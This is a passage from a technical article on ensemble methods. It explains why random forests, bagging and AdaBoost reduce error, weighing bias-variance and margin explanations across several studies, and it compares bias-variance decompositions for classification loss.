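Here yᵢ is the answer for training example i, ŷᵢ is the model's prediction for it, σ² is the variance of the noise, and the sum runs over all n examples. A model that always predicts the average training answer has one degree of freedom, because each answer moves its own prediction by 1/n. A model that reproduces every training answer has n degrees of freedom. With more degrees of freedom, more of the noise gets into the predictions.

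Mentch and Zhou estimated the degrees of freedom of forests on four simulated problems. They let each split choose among 10, 33, 67 or 100 percent of the features, where 100 percent is bagging. For any limit on tree size, forests with fewer features per split had fewer degrees of freedom.

They then varied the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the variance of the true function divided by the variance of the noise, from 0.05 to 6. In all four of their comparisons, forests that considered a third of the features at each split did better than bagging when the data were noisy, and bagging eventually did better as the data became cleaner. The best share of features to consider also rose with the signal-to-noise ratio. On 15 real data sets, they added noise to the answers and found that forests improved relative to bagging as the noise increased, apart from small initial dips on two of the sets.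 This shows that adding noise helps forests relative to bagging, but not how noisy the original data were, which nobody could measure.

A calculation with linear models shows what kind of error random features remove. Suppose the features are uncorrelated, and we average many least-squares models that each use m of the p features, picked at random. A given feature's coefficient equals the full model's estimate β̂ in the models that include it and zero in the others, so its average is (m/p)·β̂. Mentch and Zhou point out that ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, gives the same result when its penalty is (p − m)/m.

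Let a = m/p, let β be the true coefficient, and let v be the variance of β̂. The averaged coefficient has an expected squared error of

**(1 − a)²β² + a²v**

With half the features in each model, the error is β²/4 + v/4, where the first term is squared bias and the second is variance. This is lower than the full model's error, v, whenever β² is less than 3v, so averaging helps when the effect is small compared with the noise in its estimate. In this model, random features help by lowering variance more than they raise squared bias, which is the opposite of what Breiman suspected. Forests choose their splits adaptively, so they probably shrink the effects of strong features less than those of weak ones.

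In 2017, Abraham Wyner and colleagues proposed that forests succeed because they fit every training example exactly, while averaging confines the effect of each noisy example to its immediate surroundings. Mentch and Zhou also objected to this explanation, arguing that forests that predict numbers don't fit the training data exactly. Suppose that ten of eleven points on a line have the value 0 and the sixth has the value 1. About 63 percent of bootstrap samples include the sixth point, so averaging fully grown trees gives a prediction of about 0.63 there. Mentch and Zhou added that Wyner's explanation applies equally to bagging, so it can't explain what random splits contribute.

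### Equal degrees of freedom, unequal results

Liu and Mazumder (2025), in *Randomization Can Reduce Both Bias and Variance*, tested whether having fewer degrees of freedom is enough to improve on bagging. They repeated simulations of this kind on two functions and added an ensemble of bagged trees, limiting the number of leaves until the ensemble had the same degrees of freedom as the forest. The forest again had its largest lead over bagging in noisy data, but the ensemble with limited leaves did no better than ordinary bagging at any noise level. Curth and colleagues also found that degrees of freedom don't always track how well forests predict.

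Degrees of freedom are a single total over all the training examples, so two ensembles can have the same total and still make very different predictions. In another test, Liu and Mazumder labeled 10,000 points according to whether they lay inside a sphere, with 10 percent noise. Bagging and the forest recovered the sphere, but the trimmed ensemble produced a shape closer to a cube, because limiting the leaves removed detail that random splits preserved.

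The trimming result doesn't show that random splits do more than lower variance, because ensembles with equal degrees of freedom can have different variances. Liu and Mazumder took it as a sign that they do. In *When do Random Forests work?*, Christos Revelas, Otilia Boldea and Bas Werker measured squared bias and variance on one of the two functions. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.05, random splits raised the squared bias from 2.8 to 6.4 and cut the variance from 120 to 70. On that function, the forest's advantage in noisy data came entirely from lower variance.

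### A narrow jump that bagging misses

Liu and Mazumder have stronger evidence from a function of two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The function equals x₁, minus 1 where x₂ lies between 0.6 and 0.65. They generated 1,000 examples with a signal-to-noise ratio of 6 and trained 500 fully grown trees on half of them. They compared bagging with a random forest that chose one of the two features at random for each split.

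A greedy tree starts with x₁, because cutting it in the middle lowers the squared error by 0.0625. The best first cut on x₂, at 0.6, lowers it by only 0.00375, since one cut can't isolate the strip. The tree keeps cutting x₁ until another cut would lower the error by less than 0.00375, which takes two or three rounds. By then, the 25 or so training examples in the strip are spread over four to eight groups, leaving only three to six in each group to locate the strip's edges. A forest tree that happens to cut x₂ first can use all 25 or so to locate the edges.

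Random splits cut the test error by 37 percent, from 0.046 to 0.029, and the training error from 0.007 to 0.005. Liu and Mazumder interpret the lower training error as a sign of lower bias, but their own formula for it weakens that interpretation. About 63 percent of the trees are trained on any given training example and reproduce its answer exactly. The ensemble's error on that example is therefore 37 percent of the error of the remaining trees, and its squared error is about 13.5 percent of theirs. So the training error is a scaled-down version of the error on unseen cases, and it includes noise and variance as well as bias.

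Their direct measurements are better evidence. Over 500 repetitions, the forest had a squared bias of 0.00235 and a variance of 0.00493, compared with 0.00525 and 0.00838 for bagging. The individual forest trees were also less biased than the individual bagged trees, as the unchanged-bias proof implies. However, bagging's squared bias, variance and noise variance (about 0.022) add up to 0.035, well short of the reported test error of 0.046.

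Revelas and colleagues repeated the experiment with slightly smaller trees and got average errors of 0.044 for bagging and 0.032 for the forest. They also report a gain of 37 percent, but that is relative to the forest's error. Relative to bagging's error, the gain is 27 percent. The squared bias fell from 0.013 to 0.006 and the variance from 0.010 to 0.005, and these reductions do add up to the reduction in total error. In both sets of measurements, lower bias accounts for roughly half of the gain.

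So Breiman was right about at least one case. On this function, the forest's lead over bagging also grew as the data became cleaner, the opposite of what Mentch and Zhou found. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.042, the noise hid the strip, and the errors were nearly equal (2.76 for bagging and 2.72 for the forest). But Liu and Mazumder designed the function to trap greedy trees, and nobody knows how common such traps are in real data.

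### When random splits raise or lower each term

Revelas and colleagues examined a wider range of conditions, always with bagging as the baseline. Their simplest function is the sum of five independent, normally distributed features. For each setting, they trained both ensembles on 500 training sets and tested them on the same 10,000 cases:

| True function | Signal-to-noise ratio | Squared bias, bagging | Squared bias, forest | Variance, bagging | Variance, forest |
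|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five features | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.89 | 15.15 | 8.44 |
| Sum of five features | 1 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.53 |
| Sum of five features | 6 | 0.93 | 1.32 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Narrow jump | 6 | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.005 |

On the sum of five features, random splits roughly halved the variance at every noise level and raised the squared bias by about 0.4 to 0.5. In noisy data, the variance fell by far more than the squared bias rose, so random forests had lower error than bagging. In clean data, the variance was already so low that halving it did not make up for the added bias, and bagging had lower error.

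The textbook's decorrelation argument explains why the variance fell, but not why forests win in noisy data. The correlation between bagged trees was 0.15 at all three noise levels, while the correlation between forest trees was 0.09 in the noisiest data and 0.06 in the cleanest. Random splits therefore decorrelated the trees most in the cleanest data, where the forest lost.

Revelas and colleagues then fixed the signal-to-noise ratio at 1, used 250 training examples, and changed the features instead. They give the difference in error, noise included, as a percentage of the forest's error.

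Normally distributed features occasionally take extreme values. When they replaced evenly spread features in a curved function of five features, the forest's squared bias rose from 0.13 to 0.36 and bagging's from 0.05 to 0.10. The forest went from 0.4 percent better than bagging to 12.4 percent worse. Most of the damage was at extreme values of the squared feature, where the forest's trees had probably made too few cuts on it. On the function with the narrow jump, the forest lost its advantage in bias. With normal features, the strip contains only about 1.6 percent of the examples.

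When the target was the sum of five features, raising the number of irrelevant features from 1 to 25 increased squared bias from 0.09 to 0.24 for bagging and from 0.12 to 0.32 for the forest. A forest tree sometimes has only irrelevant features to choose from at a split. The forest went from 0.9 percent ahead of bagging to 1.5 percent behind.

When every pair of the five features had a correlation of 0.5, the squared bias fell from 0.08 to 0.01 for bagging and from 0.15 to 0.02 for the forest, while the variances barely changed. The forest's lead over bagging grew from 0.4 to 5.6 percent. A split that can't use the best feature loses less when another feature carries much of the same information. When the features were perfectly correlated, the two methods performed identically.

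Revelas and colleagues suggest that the result for correlated features goes beyond the view that averaging works mainly by reducing variance. But it doesn't show that averaging reduces bias. Since averaging has been proved to leave bias unchanged, correlated features must have made each tree less biased before any averaging. In most of their simulations, forests and bagging were within about 5 percent of each other, and when bagging won, it tended to win by more.

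### The same error, split in two orders

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers calculate bias and variance. Test error is an average over trained models and test cases. Revelas and colleagues prove that changing the order of averaging changes both bias and variance but not their total.

The usual order is to compute the squared bias at each test case and then average it over the cases. The other order is to average each trained model's errors over all test cases, square that average, and treat the mean of these squares over all models as the squared bias.

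Suppose two test cases both have a true value of 0, and every trained model predicts +1 for the first and −1 for the second. The usual order gives a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 0, because the models all make the same mistakes. The other order gives a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 1, because each model's errors average zero. Now suppose half the models predict +1 for both cases and the other half predict −1 for both. The usual order then gives a squared bias of 0 and a variance of 1, and the other order gives the reverse. The mean squared error is 1 in all four calculations.

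Revelas and colleagues found both orders in the literature. In some simulations, a gain appeared as lower bias with one order and lower variance with the other. They read an earlier version of Liu and Mazumder's paper as using the less common order. The finding of lower bias on the narrow jump doesn't depend on that, since Revelas and colleagues found it with the usual order. They recommend the usual order because it lets researchers estimate the variance on real data, where the true function is unknown.

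### Against a single tree

Bagging itself may change bias compared with a single ordinary tree. According to Liu and Mazumder, Peter Bühlmann and Bin Yu argued in 2002 that bagging smooths the abrupt steps in a tree's predictions and so reduces both bias and variance.

A tree with one cut shows how this can happen. Suppose it predicts 0 to the left of the cut and 1 to the right, and the cut's position varies between training sets in a bell curve around some central point. At that central point, the tree is equally likely to predict 0 or 1, so its variance is 1/4. A bagged ensemble predicts the share of bootstrap cuts to the left of the point. If those cuts scatter around the original cut as widely as the original scatters around the center, that share is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, so the ensemble's variance is 1/12, a third of the tree's.

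Bagging can raise or lower bias relative to an ordinary tree. Averaged over training sets, both predict a gradual rise from 0 to 1, but the ensemble's rise is about 1.4 times as wide because the bootstrap adds scatter to the position of the cut. The wider rise reduces bias if the true function rises even more gradually, and increases it if the true function has a sharp step. The proof that averaging leaves bias unchanged still holds, because it is about the ensemble and its own bootstrap trees, whose average prediction has the same wider rise.

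Tianxing Mei, Yingying Fan and Jinchi Lv also use a single tree as the baseline in *Exogenous Randomness Empowering Random Forests*. To isolate the effect of randomness, they study trees whose cuts don't depend on the training data.

One of their set-ups has yes/no features, five of which have equal effects on the answer. A tree of depth three can use only three of the five on any path, but random tie-breaking makes different trees use different ones. Mei and colleagues count the forest's gain from this as lower squared bias, but under the usual definition it is lower within-sample variance.

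The rest of the forest's variance depends on how many cuts two trees share. A tree of depth seven has 128 leaves, so with 1,000 examples its variance is about 0.128 times the noise variance. If two trees share only their five cuts on relevant features, the forest's variance is about 2⁵/1,000, or 0.032, times the noise variance. Mei and colleagues call irrelevant features a "blessing" because trees share fewer cuts when they make their other two on different irrelevant features. Revelas and colleagues found the opposite, but the results are compatible because they used bagging as the baseline and let trees choose cuts from noisy data, where an irrelevant feature can look relevant.

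Mei and colleagues also varied the share of features that each split could consider, which is closer to comparing forests with bagging. With five equal effects, a smaller share raised the squared bias and lowered the variance, in line with the textbook. With unequal effects, it sometimes lowered both.

### Which of Dietterich's reasons is at work?

The mechanisms in these studies resemble different reasons from Dietterich's list:

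| Work | Baseline | How the ensemble gains | Closest reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentch and Zhou | Bagging | Follows noise less closely | Statistical |
| Liu and Mazumder | Bagging | Makes useful cuts that greedy search puts off | Computational |
| Revelas and colleagues | Bagging | Usually trades more bias for less variance | Mostly statistical |
| Bühlmann and Yu | Single tree | Averages over uncertain cut positions | Statistical and representational |
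| Mei and colleagues | Single tree | Combines trees that cut on different features | Representational and statistical |

Bühlmann and Yu's argument fits Dietterich's statistical reason because the data leave the position of the cut uncertain, and his representational reason because the average has a gradual slope that no small tree can represent. The representational reason also applies to Mei and colleagues' depth-three trees, which are too small to use all five relevant features, although an average of them can.

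The narrow jump is also less purely computational than the table suggests. Trees that isolate the strip are in the hypothesis space, but greedy search delays the cuts that would produce them. The delay does harm only because so few examples remain when the tree splits on x₂. With 50,000 training examples, each of eight groups would still contain about 300 examples from the strip, and fully grown bagged trees could find its edges without random splits.

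## Does boosting reduce bias or variance?

Bagging and random forests grow every tree by the same procedure, so the trees all have the same bias, and averaging them doesn't change it. AdaBoost trains each member to correct the errors of the earlier ones, so the proof that averaging leaves bias unchanged doesn't apply. In the 1990s, researchers disagreed about how boosting works. Leo Breiman argued that it mainly lowers variance, as bagging does. Robert Schapire and Yoav Freund, who had introduced AdaBoost, measured large reductions in bias and proposed an explanation that relies on neither bias nor variance.

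### How AdaBoost reweights the examples

Code the two classes as +1 and −1, and give each of the m training examples a weight of 1/m. Each round then has three steps:

1. The learning algorithm trains a member h with a low weighted error ε, which is the total weight of the examples that h gets wrong.
2. The member receives a vote of w = ½ · ln((1 − ε)/ε). An error of 0.1 earns a vote of 1.10, an error of 0.3 earns 0.42, and an error of 0.5, which is no better than chance, earns nothing.
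3. AdaBoost multiplies the weight of each example that h got wrong by eʷ, divides the weight of each one it got right by eʷ, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one again.

Before rescaling, the examples h misclassifies have a total weight of ε · eʷ, and those it classifies correctly have a total weight of (1 − ε) · e⁻ʷ. Both equal √(ε(1 − ε)), so after rescaling the mistakes of h carry exactly half the weight. On the new weights h does no better than a coin flip, and its vote would have zero weight if the algorithm picked it again. AdaBoost therefore rules out using the same classifier twice in a row, whereas bagging leaves it to chance whether members differ.

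The ensemble's score H(x) is the sum of its members' predictions times their votes. Dietterich credits Breiman with showing in 1997 that these steps minimize the exponential loss

**J(H) = Σ exp(−yᵢ · H(xᵢ))**

Each round multiplies the average loss, J/m, by the total weight before rescaling, which is Z = 2√(ε(1 − ε)). The vote w is the value that minimizes Z. Each example that the ensemble gets wrong adds at least 1 to J, so its training error can't exceed the product of all the Zs. If every member has a weighted error of 0.4, each Z is about 0.98, and their product falls below 1/200 after 260 rounds. An ensemble trained on 200 examples then classifies all of them correctly, although no member is much better than chance.

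### A mistake that bagging repeats

Three points in a row labeled +, − and +, which no single stump can fit, show how this can remove bias. Suppose that 40 percent of the training examples lie at the left point, 35 percent at the middle one and 25 percent at the right one. The best stump predicts + on the left and − elsewhere, so it errs on the 25 percent at the right. With 1,000 examples, practically every bootstrap sample leads to the same stump, and a vote of bagged stumps errs on the same 25 percent. AdaBoost goes on as follows:

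| Round | Weight on left, middle, right | Stump | Weighted error | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | + only on the left | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.27, 0.23, 0.50 | + everywhere | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.17, 0.50, 0.33 | + only on the right | 0.17 | 0.78 |

After three rounds of boosting, the scores at the three points are 0.37, −0.73 and 0.82, and all three signs are right. Boosting removed the single stump's error, which was statistical bias because fresh training sets would have led to the same stump.

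The proof that an ensemble has the same bias as its members applies only if the members share one expected prediction. At the right-hand point, these three members predict −1, +1 and +1 on most training sets, because each is trained on differently weighted data. The bias of a boosted ensemble may therefore be higher or lower than that of its members.

The example fits Dietterich's 2000 distinction between AdaBoost and bagging. He described AdaBoost as addressing the representational problem directly, and he compared bagging to Bayesian voting because it samples hypotheses that fit the data well. A bagged vote of stumps could also represent the +, −, + pattern, but bagging doesn't choose its stumps to produce that pattern.

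### Thirty-three tasks, with and without wrong labels

Dietterich's 1999 comparison, in which randomized trees beat a single C4.5 tree on 14 of 33 tasks, also included 200 bagged trees and up to 100 trees boosted with AdaBoost. AdaBoost did best. It beat the single tree on 17 tasks and tied on the other 16, while bagging won on 11 and tied on 22. AdaBoost beat bagging on 8 tasks and lost on 1, and it beat randomized trees on 7 and lost on 1. On the sonar echoes, AdaBoost had the lowest error of the four methods, 16.4 percent.

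Dietterich then took nine tasks on which the ensembles had differed clearly and gave a random share of the examples a wrong label, in training and test data alike. The counts are wins, losses and ties for the method named first:

| Wrong labels added | AdaBoost vs. one tree | Bagging vs. one tree | Bagging vs. AdaBoost | Randomized trees vs. AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6–0–3 | 4–0–5 | 0–5–4 | 1–6–2 |
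| 5% | 3–3–3 | 6–0–3 | 5–1–3 | 3–2–4 |
| 10% | 2–3–4 | 5–0–4 | 6–1–2 | 5–1–3 |
| 20% | 3–6–0 | 7–0–2 | 6–0–3 | 5–0–4 |

Mislabeling 5% of the examples was enough to reverse the ranking of bagging and AdaBoost. Dietterich traced AdaBoost's loss of accuracy to its example weights. On one medical data set with 560 wrong labels among 2,800 examples, those 560 soon held half the total weight, which is four times as much per example as the rest. The exponential loss makes this likely. If the vote correctly rejects a false label with a score of 3, that example adds e³, or about 20, to the loss, as much as about 400 correctly labeled examples with the same score. Later members then work mostly on the false labels.

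Bagging improved relative to a single tree as the noise increased. Dietterich measured how much pairs of trees agreed beyond chance, and found that noise made bagged trees disagree more but had little effect on agreement among randomized trees. He suggested that this is because each bootstrap sample omits about 37 percent of the mislabeled examples, while randomized trees are trained on every example. Omitting a harmful example can change a tree a lot. He did not test this explanation directly.

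He didn't split these errors into bias and variance either. But random labeling mistakes would affect different examples in a new training set, so fitting them should mostly raise variance.

### Is the exponential loss the reason AdaBoost works?

Dietterich's "aggressive" AdaBoost readjusts all the votes after every new stump. It therefore minimizes the exponential loss more thoroughly than ordinary AdaBoost, but it did worse in the early rounds, so a low exponential loss can't be the whole reason for AdaBoost's success.

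The evidence is limited because it comes from one artificial problem, and the error of both versions stayed between 16 and 21 percent on the 1,000 test cases. Ordinary AdaBoost's slow fitting delayed overfitting but did not prevent it.

### Breiman against Schapire and Freund

Breiman drew his evidence mainly from boosted decision trees. A single tree's error is mostly variance, so a large improvement almost has to come from reducing variance. He also boosted linear discriminant analysis, a stable, low-variance method. Boosting hardly helped, which he attributed to the method's stability.

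Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998), in *Boosting the Margin*, answered with a method that is also fairly stable but has a great deal of bias, the decision stump. They used four of Breiman's artificial problems, with 300 training examples each, and Dietterich and Kong's six-class problem, with 200. They trained every method 1,000 times and tested it on 10,000 cases. The figures below, in percent, follow Kong and Dietterich's definitions, which count the errors of the most common prediction as bias and the rest as variance. Each cell gives the value for one member and then for the boosted ensemble:

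| Problem and members | Error | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm, stumps | 40.6 → 12.2 | 46.9 → 4.1 | −7.9 → 6.6 |
| Threenorm, stumps | 41.9 → 22.0 | 24.5 → 6.3 | 6.9 → 5.1 |
| Twonorm, stumps | 33.3 → 5.3 | 2.5 → 0.6 | 28.5 → 2.3 |
| Ringnorm, C4.5 trees | 19.0 → 4.5 | 2.0 → 0.7 | 15.5 → 2.3 |
| Threenorm, C4.5 trees | 31.9 → 18.6 | 4.7 → 2.9 | 16.7 → 5.2 |
| Twonorm, C4.5 trees | 21.6 → 4.4 | 0.5 → 0.2 | 18.7 → 1.8 |

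With full trees, Breiman's description is accurate. With stumps, it fails on two of the three problems, and on ringnorm the variance rose. The ringnorm variance starts below zero, which this definition permits, because single stumps erred less often there than their own majority prediction. Bagging the same stumps left the ringnorm bias at 46.9 and lowered the threenorm bias only to 21.6. Bagging also combines stumps by voting but doesn't produce the fall in bias, so the fall comes from the way AdaBoost builds its members.

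The split between bias and variance in boosting's gain depends on how bias is defined for classification error. Under Breiman's definitions, boosting stumps on threenorm lowered bias by 10.1 points and variance by 9.9. Under Kong and Dietterich's definitions, almost all of the same gain comes from lower bias. On ringnorm, lower bias accounts for the whole gain under both sets of definitions.

Boosting can also beat bagging at reducing variance. On twonorm, bagged stumps had a variance of 17.3 and boosted stumps 2.3. Schapire and colleagues built a small problem that shows how. Seven yes/no features each agree with the label 90 percent of the time, independently of one another, and the learner uses whichever feature did best on the training set. Over many training sets it picks each feature equally often, and a vote of all seven errs only 0.3 percent of the time. The learner therefore has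 no bias, and variance makes up nearly all of its 10 percent error. With 500 training examples, boosting cut the error to 0.6 percent, but bagging cut it only to 5.6 percent. In any given training set, one or two features look slightly better by luck, and the learner picks those again on most bootstrap samples.

The reweighting explains the difference. Once AdaBoost has used a feature, that feature is useless on the new weights, so the learner must choose another. Bagging removes only within-sample variance, and here much of the variance comes from which features happen to look best in the training set.

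Dietterich and Kong's six-class problem shows that boosting's benefits depend on the accuracy of its members. In its basic multi-class form, AdaBoost needs members with a weighted error below one half. A stump can predict at most two of the six classes. Its error was 49.5 percent, and boosting reduced this only to 49.3 percent. When Schapire and colleagues let each stump predict a set of plausible classes, boosting cut the error to 12.8 percent and the bias from 49.2 to 7.7 percent. Bagging these stumps reduced the error only to 38.6 percent. With C4.5 trees on the same problem, boosting lowered the bias from 7.7 to 5.5 percent, while bagging raised it to 8.9 percent, as it had in Dietterich and Kong's 1995 experiment.

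Both sides had relied heavily on artificial data. In 1999, Eric Bauer and Ron Kohavi ran a large comparison on both real and artificial data, using three variants of a decision-tree learner and naive Bayes, a simple and very stable method that treats features as independent within each class. Bagging lowered the variance of the unstable methods. Boosting lowered both their bias and their variance, but it raised the variance of naive Bayes. Bagging also reduced bias on some data sets, often the ones where boosting did. This is consistent with the proof that bagging leaves bias unchanged, because the proof compares bagging with a tree trained on a bootstrap sample, while Bauer and Kohavi compared it with an ordinary tree.

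How much boosting reduces bias or variance depends on the ensemble's members and the problem. Boosting tends to reduce whichever kind of error its members have most of, and in Breiman's examples that was variance.

### Margins as a third explanation

Schapire and colleagues also doubted that bias and variance were the right terms for boosting. On the letter-recognition data, a single C4.5 tree misclassified 13.8 percent of test cases, compared with 6.6 percent for 1,000 bagged trees and 3.1 percent for 1,000 boosted trees. The boosted ensemble made no training errors after only five trees, when its test error was 8.4 percent. The test error kept falling for hundreds of rounds, even though the final ensemble had more than two million nodes.

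The margins of the training examples were still changing, which the training error does not show. With more than two classes, an example's margin is the share of votes for the right class minus the largest share for any wrong class. After five rounds, 7.7 percent of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did. AdaBoost gives the most weight to the examples with the smallest margins, so it keeps working on them even after it classifies every training example correctly.

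Wide margins matter because they make a large vote nearly equivalent to a small one. Suppose the margin on an example is 0.5 in a two-class problem, so that 75 percent of the votes are right. If we draw 21 members at random in proportion to their votes, the majority of those 21 is wrong on that example less than 1 percent of the time. With a margin of 0.05 it is wrong about 41 percent of the time. An ensemble with wide margins thus behaves like a vote of a few members, however many it has, and a vote of a few members has less room to overfit. Schapire and colleagues turned this into a bound that holds for any voting method. For members with VC dimension d, and apart from constants, the error on new cases is with high probability at most

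**share of training examples with margin ≤ θ + (log(m/d)/θ) · √(d/m)**

for every θ above zero. Halving θ doubles the second term. They also proved that if every member's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, the share of training examples with a margin below θ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, for any θ smaller than γ.

An extreme example shows why a vote needs some such safeguard. Suppose some members each predict one label at a single point and the opposite label everywhere else, while the others each predict one label everywhere. For any 100 training examples, some vote of 200 such members fits them all. The right label wins by 101 votes to 99 at each training point, and the votes tie at every new point. The members are all very simple, but the vote has learned nothing that helps it classify new points. This problem shows up in its margins, which are only 0.01, but not in its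 training error, which is zero.

### What the margin account leaves open

Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bound becomes meaningful only with tens of thousands of training examples, and that AdaBoost does much better than the bound predicts. In 2002 Dietterich added that AdaBoost also works very well with large trees and neural networks, whose high VC dimension makes the bound's second term large.

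Experiments that widened the margins directly were stronger evidence against the margin theory. Breiman, and separately Adam Grove and Dale Schuurmans, changed the votes to make the smallest margin in the training set as large as possible, and the test error rose more often than it fell. On a set of 351 radar measurements, Breiman widened the margin of every example and the test error still rose. Schapire and colleagues replied that 351 examples were far too few for their theorem to apply, but they accepted that the theory was incomplete.

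Lev Reyzin and Schapire re-examined Breiman's experiments in 2006 and found that his margin-maximizing method had grown deeper trees than AdaBoost, although both methods used trees with the same number of leaves. Deeper trees are more complex, which loosens the bound. When they used stumps to keep complexity equal, Breiman's method had the larger minimum margin, but AdaBoost had larger margins on most examples and predicted better. This removes the strongest counterexample to the margin explanation, but it also means the minimum margin is the wrong measure for predicting accuracy.

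The margin account also conflicts less with the bias-variance account than it seemed to in 1998. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* expresses the margin as a function of bias and variance, both defined for zero-one loss, which counts mistakes.

In 2017, Abraham Wyner and colleagues explained AdaBoost without relying on margins or the exponential loss. They extended their explanation of random forests, that averaging models which fit the training data exactly keeps the effect of each noisy example local. On the letter data, five trees fit every training example, so one can think of a run of 1,000 trees as an average over many ensembles that each fit the data perfectly. They recommended boosting large trees without early stopping, contrary to the common advice to use weak members and stop early. On this view, the later rounds of boosting mainly reduce variance, as Breiman thought.

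Dietterich's noise experiment is hard to reconcile with their advice. His boosted trees were large, and pruning them made no significant difference on any of the 33 tasks. Yet when 20 percent of the labels were wrong, the boosted trees were less accurate than a single tree on six of nine tasks. His ensembles had at most 100 trees, which may be too few for the averaging to work, though he found that 40 were enough on most tasks.

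Da Cunha, Larsen and Zou proved in 2026 that bagging whole AdaBoost ensembles uses training data almost as well as possible. This suggests that AdaBoost leaves some variance, since averaging over resampled training sets helps a learner only if its predictions vary with the sample. However, the theorem concerns worst cases and doesn't separate bias from variance.

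## Does the mapping change when the loss is not squared error?

Breiman's definitions of bias and variance gave a different account of the same boosted stumps than Kong and Dietterich's did, because there are no agreed definitions for classification. The split into noise, squared bias and variance relies on squaring the error, but people usually judge classifiers by 0-1 loss. This loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the share of mistakes.

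### Why counted mistakes don't split cleanly

Suppose that, over many training sets, 60 percent of the hypotheses predict + for a certain case and 40 percent predict −. The expected error is 0.4 if the true label is + and 0.6 if it is −. In a split like the one for squared error, the variance V would describe only how the predictions scatter, so it would be the same for both labels. The bias would be the loss of some central prediction, which can only be 0 or 1. If the central prediction is +, V must be 0.4 when the label is +, but when the label is −, 1 + V = 0.6, so V must be −0.4. Choosing − as the central prediction leads to a similar contradiction.

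Squared error avoids the problem because its central prediction doesn't have to be one of the classes. With + coded as 1 and − as 0, the average prediction is 0.6 and the variance is 0.24 for either label. The squared bias is 0.16 if the label is + and 0.36 if it is −. Adding the variance gives the correct totals of 0.4 and 0.6.

Heskes (2025), in *Bias-variance decompositions*, calls a decomposition clean if the noise depends only on the labels, the variance only on the predictions, and the bias only on a central label and a central prediction, and if the three add up to the expected loss. He proved that, under mild conditions, the only losses with a clean decomposition are Bregman divergences and versions of them on a transformed scale. A Bregman divergence is the height of a convex curve above its tangent at the prediction, measured at the true value. The curve q² gives squared error,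 and another curve gives the divergence behind cross-entropy, the loss used to train most classifiers. 0-1 loss and absolute error don't belong to the family. Brown and Ali had described the exact conditions for a bias-variance decomposition as an open question a year earlier.

### Variance can lower the error

In a two-class problem without noise, an ensemble of 21 independently trained members can do better or worse than a single member, depending on the input. On an input where each member is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 83 percent of the time. On an input where that probability is 0.4, the majority is right only about 17 percent of the time. The members disagree equally often on both inputs. Voting removes most of the variation around the most common prediction, which raises accuracy if that prediction is right and lowers it if it is wrong.

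If most members are right on 80 percent of inputs and wrong on the other 20 percent, a single member is wrong on 44 percent of cases and the vote on 30 percent. Voting removes 18 points of overall error on the first group and adds 4.5 on the second. As more members are added, the vote's error approaches 20 percent, the share of inputs on which the most common prediction is wrong.

Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition and its Applications*, built this effect into his definitions in 2000. His "main prediction" is the one with the lowest average loss against all the predictions that different training sets produce. For squared error that is the mean, and for 0-1 loss it is the most frequent class. Bias is the loss of the main prediction, and variance is the average loss of single predictions measured against the main one. With two classes and no noise,

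**error = bias + variance, where the main prediction is right**

**error = bias − variance, where it is wrong**

Domingos concluded that classification tolerates variance better than regression does, and he suggested that this helps explain why unstable methods such as decision trees classify well. When he measured C4.5 trees on 30 data sets, variance lowered the error on inputs where the main prediction was wrong, which typically offset a large part of the error that variance added on the other inputs. The best ensemble would therefore reduce variance only where the main prediction is right. Boosting reduced variance by 3.0 points on those inputs and by 0.5 points where the main prediction was wrong.

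With more than two classes, only some of the variance on a biased input helps, because a prediction that departs from a wrong answer may land on another wrong answer. James (2003), in *Variance and Bias for General Loss Functions*, gives an example with noise. The true class is A half the time, B 40 percent of the time and C 10 percent. Always answering B would be wrong 60 percent of the time. Now compare two classifiers that both answer B half the time:

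| | Answers A | Answers B | Answers C | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans toward A | 40% | 50% | 10% | 59% |
| Leans toward C | 10% | 50% | 40% | 71% |

Both classifiers depart from their most common answer half the time, so James assigns both a variance of 0.5. That variance lowers the error by one point for the classifier that leans toward A and raises it by 11 points for the one that leans toward C. James therefore separates the variance, which measures scatter, from the "variance effect", the change in error that the scatter causes. He likewise separates bias from its "systematic effect". For squared error, bias and variance each equal their effect. On the data sets he examined, the variance and its effect usually rose and fell together, with a median correlation of 81 percent.

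### One example under four definitions

The other definitions differ mainly in how they treat inputs with a wrong main prediction. Dietterich and Kong defined variance as the expected error minus the bias, so it can be negative. Domingos pointed out that this is his own variance with the sign included. Breiman counted all the avoidable error on an input as bias if the main prediction is wrong, and as variance if it is right. In 1996, Ron Kohavi and David Wolpert applied the squared-error formula to the class probabilities, as in the calculation with + coded as 1.

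The table shows how each definition divides the error on the two kinds of input, first for one member and then for the vote of 21:

| Definitions | Bias, mostly-right input | Variance, mostly-right input | Bias, mostly-wrong input | Variance, mostly-wrong input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietterich and Kong | 0 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.17 | 1 → 1 | −0.40 → −0.17 |
| Domingos | 0 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.17 | 1 → 1 | 0.40 → 0.17 (subtracted) |
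| Breiman | 0 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.17 | 0.60 → 0.83 | 0 → 0 |
| Kohavi and Wolpert | 0.16 → 0.03 | 0.24 → 0.14 | 0.36 → 0.68 | 0.24 → 0.14 |

On the mostly-right input, voting lowers the error from 0.40 to 0.17. Dietterich and Kong, Domingos, and Breiman would count this gain as lower variance, but Kohavi and Wolpert would count more than half of it as lower bias. On the mostly-wrong input, Kohavi and Wolpert, like Breiman, would say the vote raised the bias, while Dietterich and Kong would say it removed variance that had been lowering the error. James's two effects match Dietterich and Kong's figures here because the example has two classes and no noise.

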